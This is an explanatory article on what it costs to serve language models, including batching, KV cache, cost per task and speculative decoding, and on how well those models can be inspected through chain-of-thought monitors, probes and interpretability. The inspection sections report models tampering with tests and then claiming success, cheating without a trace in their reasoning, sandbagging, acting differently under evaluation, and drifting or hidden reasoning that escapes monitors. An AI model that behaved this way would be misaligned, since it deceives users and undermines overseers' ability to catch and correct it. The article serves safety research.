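# How the cost of running AI models shapes their design and how well they can be inspected

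## What it costs to serve a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model once and then run it continuously for customers, which engineers call *inference* or *serving*. Every word a customer sends or receives takes computing time, which costs money, so developers have redesigned their models to need less of it. Some of these redesigns also change how much people can learn about what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes, measuring the numbers inside it or trying to explain its mechanism. The reasons for choosing each design depend on which parts of serving cost the most.

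### How a model answers

Models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model consists of *weights*, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same during serving. The weights form *layers*, often several dozen, and each token passes through them in order. The token is represented by a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which each layer transforms by multiplying them by its weights. After the last layer, the model turns the activations into a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one.

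Nearly all current models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer's layers contain *attention*, a step that lets each token use information from earlier tokens. For every token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the *KV cache* instead of recomputing them.

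Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or between actions. Generating a token of reasoning takes as much computation as generating a token of the answer.

### Why decoding waits for memory

A server handles a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it runs the whole prompt through the model at once and fills the KV cache. In *decoding*, it writes the answer one token at a time, and it cannot start on a token until it has the previous one. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training because the chip has plenty of parallel work and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Each decoding step involves little arithmetic but must fetch a lot of data from memory.

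These chips are mostly GPUs, processors with thousands of arithmetic units and a separate bank of fast memory that holds the weights. At each decoding step, the GPU moves the weights from memory to the arithmetic units and, for a single user, uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts this at about two operations per byte of weights. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still a useful reference point, can read 3.35 terabytes and do roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 600 operations for every byte it reads. Decoding for one user needs about two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

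A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second needs about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights once. Because generating each token requires one such read, a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply.

The remedy is to serve many users together. A *batch* is a set of requests that the server decodes in the same step. The GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so the users share the cost of the fetch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the time for one step, when the texts are short and one GPU does all the work, as

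time per step = max( *p·N / B* , 2*·N·b / C* )

where *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the batch size and *C* the operations per second. The first term is the time for reading, the second the time for arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one counts. With the 70-billion-weight model, and Erdil's rental price of two dollars an hour for an H100, the formula gives these figures:

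| Batch size | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
| 64 | 21 ms | 4.5 ms | 48 | 3,060 | $0.18 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 21 ms | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

A batch of 64 costs the first user nothing in speed and cuts the cost of a token to a sixty-fourth. The gain stops near 300, where reading and arithmetic take equally long. A larger batch only makes everyone wait. (These are ideal numbers. Erdil assumes that in practice a chip sustains about 75 percent of its bandwidth and 70 percent of its arithmetic speed.)

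Newer chips change these figures but don't remove the problem. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation has eight stacks of memory at about 2 terabytes per second each, according to Ma and Patterson's table. That would raise the maximum speed for a single user to about 230 tokens per second. But arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth. On Nvidia's GPUs, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The fast memory is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson show that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary memory fell by roughly half.

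### What the cache adds

The table leaves out the KV cache, which is already a serious omission at a batch size of 64. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and after the weights are loaded, 10 gigabytes remain for the caches of all 64 users.

The size of one user's cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers (two bytes each) needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, for each token of text. The 10 spare gigabytes therefore hold about 30,000 tokens, which is fewer than 500 for each of the 64 users. That is one reason why providers spread a model over several GPUs. A single user with 100,000 tokens of text, say a large code base, needs about 33 gigabytes.

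The cache takes up memory, and attention also has to read all of it for each new token. Batching doesn't reduce these reads per token, because users share the weights but each has their own cache. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory traffic per decoded token as *W/n + K(t)*, where *W* is the bytes of weights, *n* is the number of users in the batch, and *K(t)* is the size of the user's cache at a text length of *t*. In the running example with 64 users, the first term is 1.1 gigabytes. The second is 0.33 gigabytes after 1,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes after 100,000, so the total traffic per token is about 24 times higher at the longer length.

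Erdil works through the case of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. Its cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. Once a batch holds more than seven users with contexts this long, the server spends more time reading caches than reading weights, and the cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reaches the same general conclusion, that memory bandwidth limits attention during decoding at any batch size.

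Designers have worked for years to reduce this cost. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Erdil calculates that without such sharing, long-context decoding could use less than 1 percent of an Nvidia chip's arithmetic capacity. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further with its V3 model, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. This takes about 60 kilobytes per token but requires extra arithmetic. At long contexts and slow serving speeds, it makes V3 about six times cheaper to serve than Mistral Large 2.

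### Cost per token against speed per user

A provider chooses both the cost and the speed of serving a model. It can split the model across ten GPUs instead of running it on one, so that each GPU reads a tenth of the weights and the step takes less time. Providers can't keep gaining speed this way by adding more chips, and Erdil modeled the trade-off between cost and speed to find out why.

The model has four constraints. Two are familiar: the arithmetic speed of the chips and their memory bandwidth. The other two arise when GPUs work as a team. Each chip computes only part of a matrix multiplication, so the chips have to exchange and add up their partial results before the next one can start. Network bandwidth limits how much data they exchange per second. Latency is the fixed delay of each exchange, which the team pays even when the message is tiny. Put together, the time per token is

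network and start-up time + max( bytes read / total bandwidth , operations / total arithmetic speed )

Erdil's program tries many batch sizes and numbers of chips for a given model and type of chip. It keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on both cost and speed. These form a curve, with slow, cheap tokens at one end and fast, expensive ones at the other.

For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 8-bit weights, one favourable trade-off between speed and cost uses 7 H100s and a batch of 109. Each user gets 99 tokens a second, at $0.37 per million tokens. The fastest possible setup uses 24 H100s and reaches 152 tokens a second. Adding more chips slows the model down because of the latency of communication between them. A standard transformer needs about four exchanges between chips per layer, each with a base delay of 6.8 microseconds. With 80 layers, this makes 320 exchanges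 and adds 2.2 milliseconds per token to the time spent reading weights. The delay grows with the number of chips.

This qualifies the simple account of decoding as a wait for memory. For short texts, by Erdil's estimate, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only 20 percent or less, since the exchanges take as long as before. For long texts the cache reads dominate and bandwidth becomes the main constraint again. Some other results bear on how developers shape their models:

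- A dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) runs at a speed roughly proportional to one over the square root of its size. Four times the weights means half the speed.
- Layers are worse for speed than width. In a simplified version of the model, the shortest possible time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only with the two-thirds power of their width.
- Prefill uses the hardware about three to five times better than decoding does, for short texts. That roughly explains why sellers have charged about three times as much for output as for input.

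Erdil did not fit the cost curves to data, but they come close to what commercial providers achieved in 2024. The one exception was the best provider of Llama 3 70B, which was faster for its price than the curve allowed, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concludes that this provider must have used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, or something similar. The dollar amounts apply to the H100 and models of its time, so the ratios and the shapes of the curves are more reliable.

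### Price per token, cost per token, cost per task

A provider's list *price per token* is fixed, but its *cost per token* changes with the length of the text and how many other customers share the batch. Among the models in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, list prices in October 2026 ranged from $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens to $10 and $50.

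Aun and colleagues prove that no fixed charge per request can match this cost exactly. Suppose 64 users, each with 1,000 tokens of text, want one more token. If the server decodes for them together, it reads the weights once and 64 caches, about 91 gigabytes in the running example. If it serves them one after another, it reads the weights 64 times, about 4,500 gigabytes. A fixed charge per request would be the same in both cases, although the second causes about fifty times as much memory traffic. In experiments with a simulated service calibrated on real GPUs, charging by a flat count of tokens mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. Charging separately for prefill and decoding, and then correcting for how full the batches were, reduced the factor to 1.06.

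Customers mostly care about a third quantity, the *cost per completed task*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 10 cents, while one that costs 6 cents and succeeds nine times in ten has a cost-of-pass of about 6.7 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A customer who plans to retry until the answer is right also needs a way to recognise a right answer, which is easy for software with tests and hard for legal advice.

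Their measurements, on models from 2024 and early 2025, show that which model is cheaper depends on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, cost about eight times as much per correct answer as GPT-4o, which does not. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a correct answer cost $2.85 with o1 and $14.01 with GPT-4o. (Both AIME figures allow for hiring a human expert wherever that is cheaper than the model.) Although o1's tokens were more expensive, it was cheaper on these problems because it produced correct answers more often. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a later comparison in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 cases.

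Much of the cost depends on the number of tokens, and many of those tokens are written reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of running reasoning models on benchmarks. The share is so high partly because the final answer to a benchmark question is often a single letter or number. The breakdown is different for agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), an agent on a coding task uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model that answers one reasoning question, and most of them are text the agent has already read. In the runs at low reasoning effort in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but 27 percent of the bill at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3, while output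 made up under 4 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the bill.

The second split comes partly from pricing as well as from the hardware. Sellers typically charge a twentieth to a tenth of the normal input price for a cached token. But the model rereads that token throughout decoding, and Aun and colleagues calculate that, for a 420-token answer from a small Llama model, it actually costs about 0.64 times as much to serve as an uncached one. Sellers cover the difference through the price of output. Customers who want a smaller bill will therefore look first at output, including the chain of thought, while providers have more reason to worry about the cache than their prices suggest.

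Costs vary widely between models. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, an average run on a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese model. These figures are per attempt, so the gap in cost per correct answer could be larger or smaller, depending on how often each model succeeded. Cost per task is also a selling point. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic advertised that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

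### How large the bills are

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss was 109 percent of revenue, down from 150 percent the quarter before, and the company had regained its growth partly through aggressive price cuts. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, is a closer measure of the cost of serving than operating loss, which also includes research, training and staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI's gross margin rose from 33 to 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, direct costs take 61 cents of every dollar customers pay, and a price cut without a matching fall in costs reduces the remaining 39 cents.

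Anthropic is in a better position, though computing is its largest expense too. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing capacity. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in about two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to Tully's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It has also signed contracts for $630 billion of future capacity and cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. Dina puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and the adjusted operating margin at 15 percent. Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. A company with so much fixed capacity gains from cheap serving even when it makes a profit, because it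 can use the capacity it saves to serve other customers.

Besides changing the chips or the batch size, a developer can lower these bills by changing four quantities in the model itself.

| Cost | Where it comes from | Designs that reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight reads | Each decoding step fetches the weights from memory | Speculative decoding, which checks several drafted tokens per fetch; quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits |
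| KV cache | Each user's cache grows with the text, and every step rereads it | State-space layers, which keep a memory of fixed size; quantization of the cache |
| Arithmetic | In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights | Mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks |
| Number of tokens | Each token of reasoning or answer adds to the decoding work | Shorter chains of thought; latent reasoning, for example in looped layers, which keeps intermediate steps in the activations |

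## What it means to inspect a model

*Inspectability* is how well people can find out, by any method, what a model is doing and why. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists what overseers hope to catch: mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.

The simplest evidence is the model's behavior, meaning its answers and its *tool calls* (commands to other software, such as a web search or a file deletion). This behavior often doesn't show why the model acted. For example, deleting a log file looks the same whether the agent was freeing disk space or covering up a failed test.

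### Reading, measuring and explaining

The most direct way to learn why a model did something is to read its chain of thought. Models produce far too much of this text for people to read, so a second model, the *monitor*, usually reads it and flags suspicious passages. Software can then block the action, or a person can take a closer look. The monitor needs the raw text, which many developers do not share. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared models from several companies but had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series because outside users could see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

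A *probe* reads one property from the activations. To build one that detects false statements, a researcher runs the model on perhaps a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, saves the activations of one layer and fits the formula

score = σ( *w·a + b* )

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights of the same length, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that false sentences score near 1 and true ones near 0. Once fitted, the probe needs one multiplication per activation, a few thousand in all, which is almost nothing next to the model's own arithmetic. What it finds is a correlation. A high score means that the layer contains information about the property, but the model may not use that information. A probe fitted on staged lies may also be responding to the staging.

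The third kind of inspection, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to explain which internal steps produce a behaviour. One obstacle is that a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* therefore translates the activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero at any given moment:

*f* = max(0, *W·a + c*)  and  *â* = *V·f + e*

Here *f* is the list of features and *â* is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from them. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *c* and *e* to make

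‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ · (sum of *f*)

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what it stands for. The rebuilding is never exact, and the part that goes missing may matter.

*Circuit analysis* traces how features in early layers drive features in later ones. Suppose a model correctly names the currency of the country whose capital is Lima. If it first identifies the country and then recalls the currency, a feature for Peru should become active in the middle layers, and replacing that feature with one for Japan should change the answer from sol to yen. This experiment tests whether the feature causes the answer, which a probe alone can't do.

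According to Taylor, a researcher at the institute, companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, while the more advanced methods remain experimental tools for auditing. Companies also combine these methods with other checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for checking the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes and passes cases to a reviewing model, then to an investigating agent, and finally to people.

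All three kinds of inspection require that the model inspected be the one customers get. But after the inspection, a provider can round the weights to fewer bits or run the model with less reasoning per question. Guan and colleagues point out that the amount of reasoning is "currently a deployment choice", so a result for long reasoning may not hold for the same weights on a cheaper setting. Customers see only the output text and can't easily tell which version produced it.

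### Legible, faithful and monitorable

People sometimes call a chain of thought "transparent" without distinguishing three qualities. The text is *legible* if a person can read it. It is *faithful* if it reports what caused the model's answer or action. It is *monitorable* for a given property, such as whether the model cheated, if a monitor can use the text to detect that property.

A chain of thought can leave things out and still be monitorable. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not completely faithful, because the omitted step contributed to the result, but a monitor that can multiply can easily follow it. A monitor can also detect misconduct from incomplete reasoning. In one of their earlier tests, a model faced a coding task that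 was impossible to solve honestly, and its reasoning included the remark that replacing the clock function "is arguably cheating". A monitor needs little more than that remark to detect the misconduct, however much of the remaining computation the text omits.

Text can also be faithful without being monitorable. If a model reports its reasoning accurately in French, a monitor that can't read French will detect nothing. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, and a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

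A model's reasoning can be readable and still not reveal that the model cheated. In another run of OpenAI's impossible coding task, the model tampered with the tests, wrote nothing suspicious in its reasoning and told the user that it had fixed the code. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating also tried to cheat, often without any reasoning about it in the chain of thought, and the models did not reliably report it when asked.

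The best-known cases of poor legibility come from models whose full reasoning the public cannot see. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that works with OpenAI, has read large amounts of this reasoning. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about Schoen's findings, reports that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more frequent during training than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that they keep roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time. The rest of the time, their meaning is too vague to determine. For example, "disclaimer illusions" might appear in the middle of a mathematics problem, with no connection to the surrounding text.

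Some strange text can still be monitored, however, because the model's plan is clear despite the odd wording. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a model used "Myself" to mean the particular copy of it that was running, and wrote that Myself could defect because the copies would vanish once they had the reward.

Schulz (2025) distinguishes reasoning that never becomes text, which researchers call *neuralese*, from written reasoning that people can't decode. The second kind may involve *linguistic drift*, where words gradually change their meaning; *steganography*, where harmless-looking sentences hide a message; or *alien reasoning*, where people can't follow the steps. A better monitor might cope with drift, but it can't read reasoning that the model never wrote down.

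### Why hard tasks leave a written record

Monitors would depend on luck without some reason to expect important reasoning to appear in text. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK institute and elsewhere found such a reason in the way a transformer moves information.

When attention draws on earlier tokens, each layer can use only what the layers below it produced for those tokens. Information therefore moves forward through the text and upward through the layers. The model can send information from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token, which enters the first layer at the next step.

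This limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing. If each layer performs one step, a model with 80 layers can take 80 steps in a row. A longer prompt doesn't raise that limit, because it adds parallel work but no depth. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, would have to pass through written text at least a dozen times. The text serves as the model's *working memory*, but its capacity is small. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations that produce it consist of thousands of numbers.

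Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand that text by default. They call this the *externalized reasoning property*. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on models using words as people do, a pattern they learn from training on human writing. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using tokens with meanings that people wouldn't recognize.

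Many tasks don't require written reasoning, but models often write it anyway. Korbak and colleagues call this *propensity*, as opposed to *necessity*. Models that exploited a flaw in a test have even written sentences such as "Let's hack". One reason they write so openly is that developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded only the final answer, so training put little direct pressure on the reasoning to look innocent. Monitors can catch a lot of misconduct by reading this text, but when the text is clean, it is weaker evidence of good behavior than it would be on a hard task. Guan and colleagues found misconduct with no trace in the reasoning in a set of tasks with broken tools or missing information. In these tasks, a model could misbehave just by claiming success, which takes no planning.

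The argument also has a gap on hard tasks, because a model might write out a long, harmless calculation but make a short, harmful decision inside its layers. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and they leave open whether the most serious harms need long reasoning. They think sabotage is likely to need it, as is a model copying its own weights to another computer, because both take planning and concealment. Long reasoning is less likely to be needed where people have already given an AI system control over something dangerous and one bad action is enough to cause serious harm.

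"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the chance to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because several ordinary development decisions could end it. More reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could pull the reasoning away from normal English. Training the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or more presentable, could weaken its connection to what the model does. Training on the final answer can also change the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both. A new architecture could do long reasoning in its activations, without needing text.

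Two of these changes, shorter reasoning and reasoning in activations, can also save money. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise names both commercial and technical pressures as threats to monitorability. But some cheaper designs still rely on the chain of thought. The Forum notes that mixture-of-experts models, like other standard transformers, can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without it.

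Researchers can test parts of the argument separately. *No-CoT capability*, how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning, measures how much the model still needs to write its reasoning out. *CoT controllability*, how well a model can change what its chain of thought contains when instructed to, bears on whether the text could mislead. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Schulz makes a similar safety argument, in which a developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities it has with one.

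### How to score monitorability

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability directly. Their score, which they call g-mean², is

true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the property, say cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor leaves alone. Take a monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest runs, and apply it to two models, one of which cheats much more often:

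| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with cheating, out of 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 400 | 16 |
| Honest runs flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 14% |
| True positive rate × true negative rate | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The two models differ only in that B cheats less. This lowers the share of flags that are correct, which makes B look much harder to monitor, but the product is the same for both. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0 on the product, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25.

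To compute the score, researchers need evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from its reasoning. The OpenAI team built three kinds of evaluation to provide it.

*Intervention evaluations* change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor detects its influence. Suppose a model picks answer D on a multiple-choice question 25 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time when the prompt mentions that a professor favours D. The hint raises the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71 percent, of the D answers given when the hint is present, though nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks for true positives if it attributes at least 71 percent of those answers to the hint, and about half marks if it attributes 35 percent. Other versions are closer to real use, such as a medical case presented with and without the patient's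 own diagnosis.

*Process evaluations* use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, a researcher observes a muon, a short-lived particle, and the model has to work out its speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three routes to the answer, each using particular theorems. A model that gets the right number has almost certainly taken one of these routes, and the monitor has to find it in the text. A model that gets the wrong number may still have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error, so the team counts only true positives here.

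*Outcome-property evaluations* rely on facts visible in the result. For example, if a coding task is impossible but its tests pass, the model must have tampered with them.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost all settings, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only tool calls, their results and the final answer. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Scores tended to rise as the reasoning got longer. Monitors did very poorly at detecting when a model was flattering the user in judgements about personal quarrels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only Anthropic model in the comparison, had the lowest score for its chain of thought but a relatively high one for its actions. Every monitor was an OpenAI model, so some of OpenAI's lead over other companies could come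 from monitors being better at reading the style of related models.

The team also checked whether the tests would detect deliberate damage. They rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought shrank, some to single filler words such as "Weasel", and the score dropped sharply. A second model, which they penalised for mentioning three specific topics, got worse on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a smaller set of tests could easily have missed the damage.

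Apparent declines also need checking. During one training run, the monitor's score for detecting *sandbagging*, deliberately poor performance, seemed to fall. In their 2026 follow-up, Guan and colleagues traced this to chance. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was being penalized for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened. The researchers now use 60 percent of the samples to decide whether an intervention had a real effect, and only the other 40 percent to compute the score.

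The same tests work for any evidence that a monitor can receive, including activations, so researchers could use them to compare a probe with a chain-of-thought monitor on the same runs. Guan and colleagues suggest that the results for actions alone indicate how monitorable a model would be if it wrote no reasoning. In their tests, monitorability from actions alone was usually fairly low.

### How oversight could weaken

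*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK institute published in May 2026, examines the whole range of evidence. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse. It divides oversight into *auditing* a model before release, *monitoring* it during training or use, and *investigating* after something has gone wrong.

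The validity of some audits is already threatened by models that detect a test and behave differently in it. This is another way the model examined can behave differently from the model served, even if the weights are identical. Auditors can examine the activations instead, but their tools work best while a model's internal concepts resemble human ones, and further training may shift those concepts.

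The report treats the chain of thought as the most informative signal available for monitoring, and as one under heavy pressure. The most drastic threat to it would be an architecture that reasons in hidden internal states. Monitors that watch only actions would then provide a minimum of protection, mainly for tasks where harmful actions are easy to recognize. Communication between agents is another source of evidence, and so far it is mostly in text.

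Investigating an incident requires a record of the system's state at the time. Today's systems store their memories as text, which a person can read months later. Future systems might store them as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions. An investigator might then be unable to reconstruct what the system had remembered, or even which weights it was using. The report therefore recommends that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce what happened.

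Most of this is expert judgement about what could happen before AI fully automates AI research, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether architectures with hidden reasoning will become dominant and whether watching and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm. Taylor, who led the report, thinks that current oversight is fairly good and that developers can usually catch deliberate misconduct. But the institute has since measured many of the relevant properties, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

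### Questions for a cheaper design

Whether a cheaper design makes a model harder to inspect depends on what evidence it removes, what evidence it adds and which tools people have to rebuild. A looped model may carry out steps in its activations that an ordinary transformer would have to write down, so a monitor has less text to read. Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model chooses a few sub-networks for each token, and a developer can record those choices. Quantization keeps both the text and the activations but slightly changes the activation values, so someone has to check whether existing probes still work.

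The amount of rebuilding also varies by tool. To rebuild a probe, a researcher collects fresh activations and refits a few thousand parameters. To rebuild sparse autoencoders, the researcher may have to train one for every layer and then work out again what tens of thousands of features represent.

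## Speculative decoding and quantization

A provider can make a trained model cheaper to serve without redesigning it. In speculative decoding, a cheaper model drafts tokens and the main model checks them, which can preserve the main model's output probabilities exactly. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. This changes the model a little, so anyone who audited the original must check how much of the audit still holds.

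### Drafting and checking

Once the chip has fetched the weights for a decoding step, it could process several tokens in about the same time as one, but it doesn't know yet what those tokens will be. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, let a much smaller model guess. One round works as follows:

1. The small model writes *k* tokens one after another. The server keeps the probability *q* that the small model gave to each.
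2. The main model reads all *k* drafts in one pass and computes its own probability *p* for every possible token at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the server accepts each draft with probability min(1, *p/q*).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that draft and everything after it. It then samples a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is max(0, *p − q*) for each token, scaled so that the values add up to 1.
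5. If it has accepted all *k* drafts, it samples one more token from the main model's distribution for the next position.

Suppose the next word can only be "red", "blue" or "green".

| | red | blue | green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main model's probability, *p* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small model's probability, *q* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rejected, then replaced by | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
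| Final probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The small model drafts "red" too often, so the server accepts "red" only five times in seven. It always accepts "blue" and "green", which the small model drafts too rarely. The chance of a rejection is therefore 0.2, and the leftover distribution splits this evenly between "blue" and "green".

The same result holds for any two distributions. A token is accepted from the draft with probability min(*p*, *q*). The chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, *p − q*) over all tokens, which cancels the scaling in step 4, so the token comes out as a replacement with probability *p* − min(*p*, *q*). These two probabilities add up to *p*, so a bad draft model wastes time but doesn't change the probabilities of the main model's output.

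How much time the method saves depends on the acceptance rate *a*, the average chance that the server accepts a draft. A round always produces one token. It produces a second if the server accepts the first draft, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. If the chance is the same at every position, the expected number is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this gives 3.36 tokens for each pass through the main model. Drafting also takes time, so if one step of the small model takes 5 percent as long as one step of the main model, the speedup is 3.36 / 1.2, or 2.8.

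Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, serving one request at a time. A draft model with 77 million weights made English-to-German translation 2.6 times as fast under ordinary sampling, and 3.4 times as fast when the server always picked the most probable token. Under ordinary sampling, a draft model ten times larger raised the acceptance rate from 0.62 to 0.71, but it was so slow that the speedup fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

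Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic because the main model also processes drafted tokens that the server then discards. For the 70-billion-weight model from the first section, with short texts, four drafted tokens per round and 64 users, the arithmetic for one check takes about 22 milliseconds. That is roughly as long as reading the weights, so the arithmetic adds almost no time. With 300 users, a check takes 105 milliseconds and yields 3.36 tokens per user, or 31 milliseconds per token, which is slower than the 21 milliseconds without drafting. Speculative decoding therefore suits servers with few users. It also suits long texts, because a check reads each user's KV cache once for several tokens, whereas batching doesn't reduce these reads.

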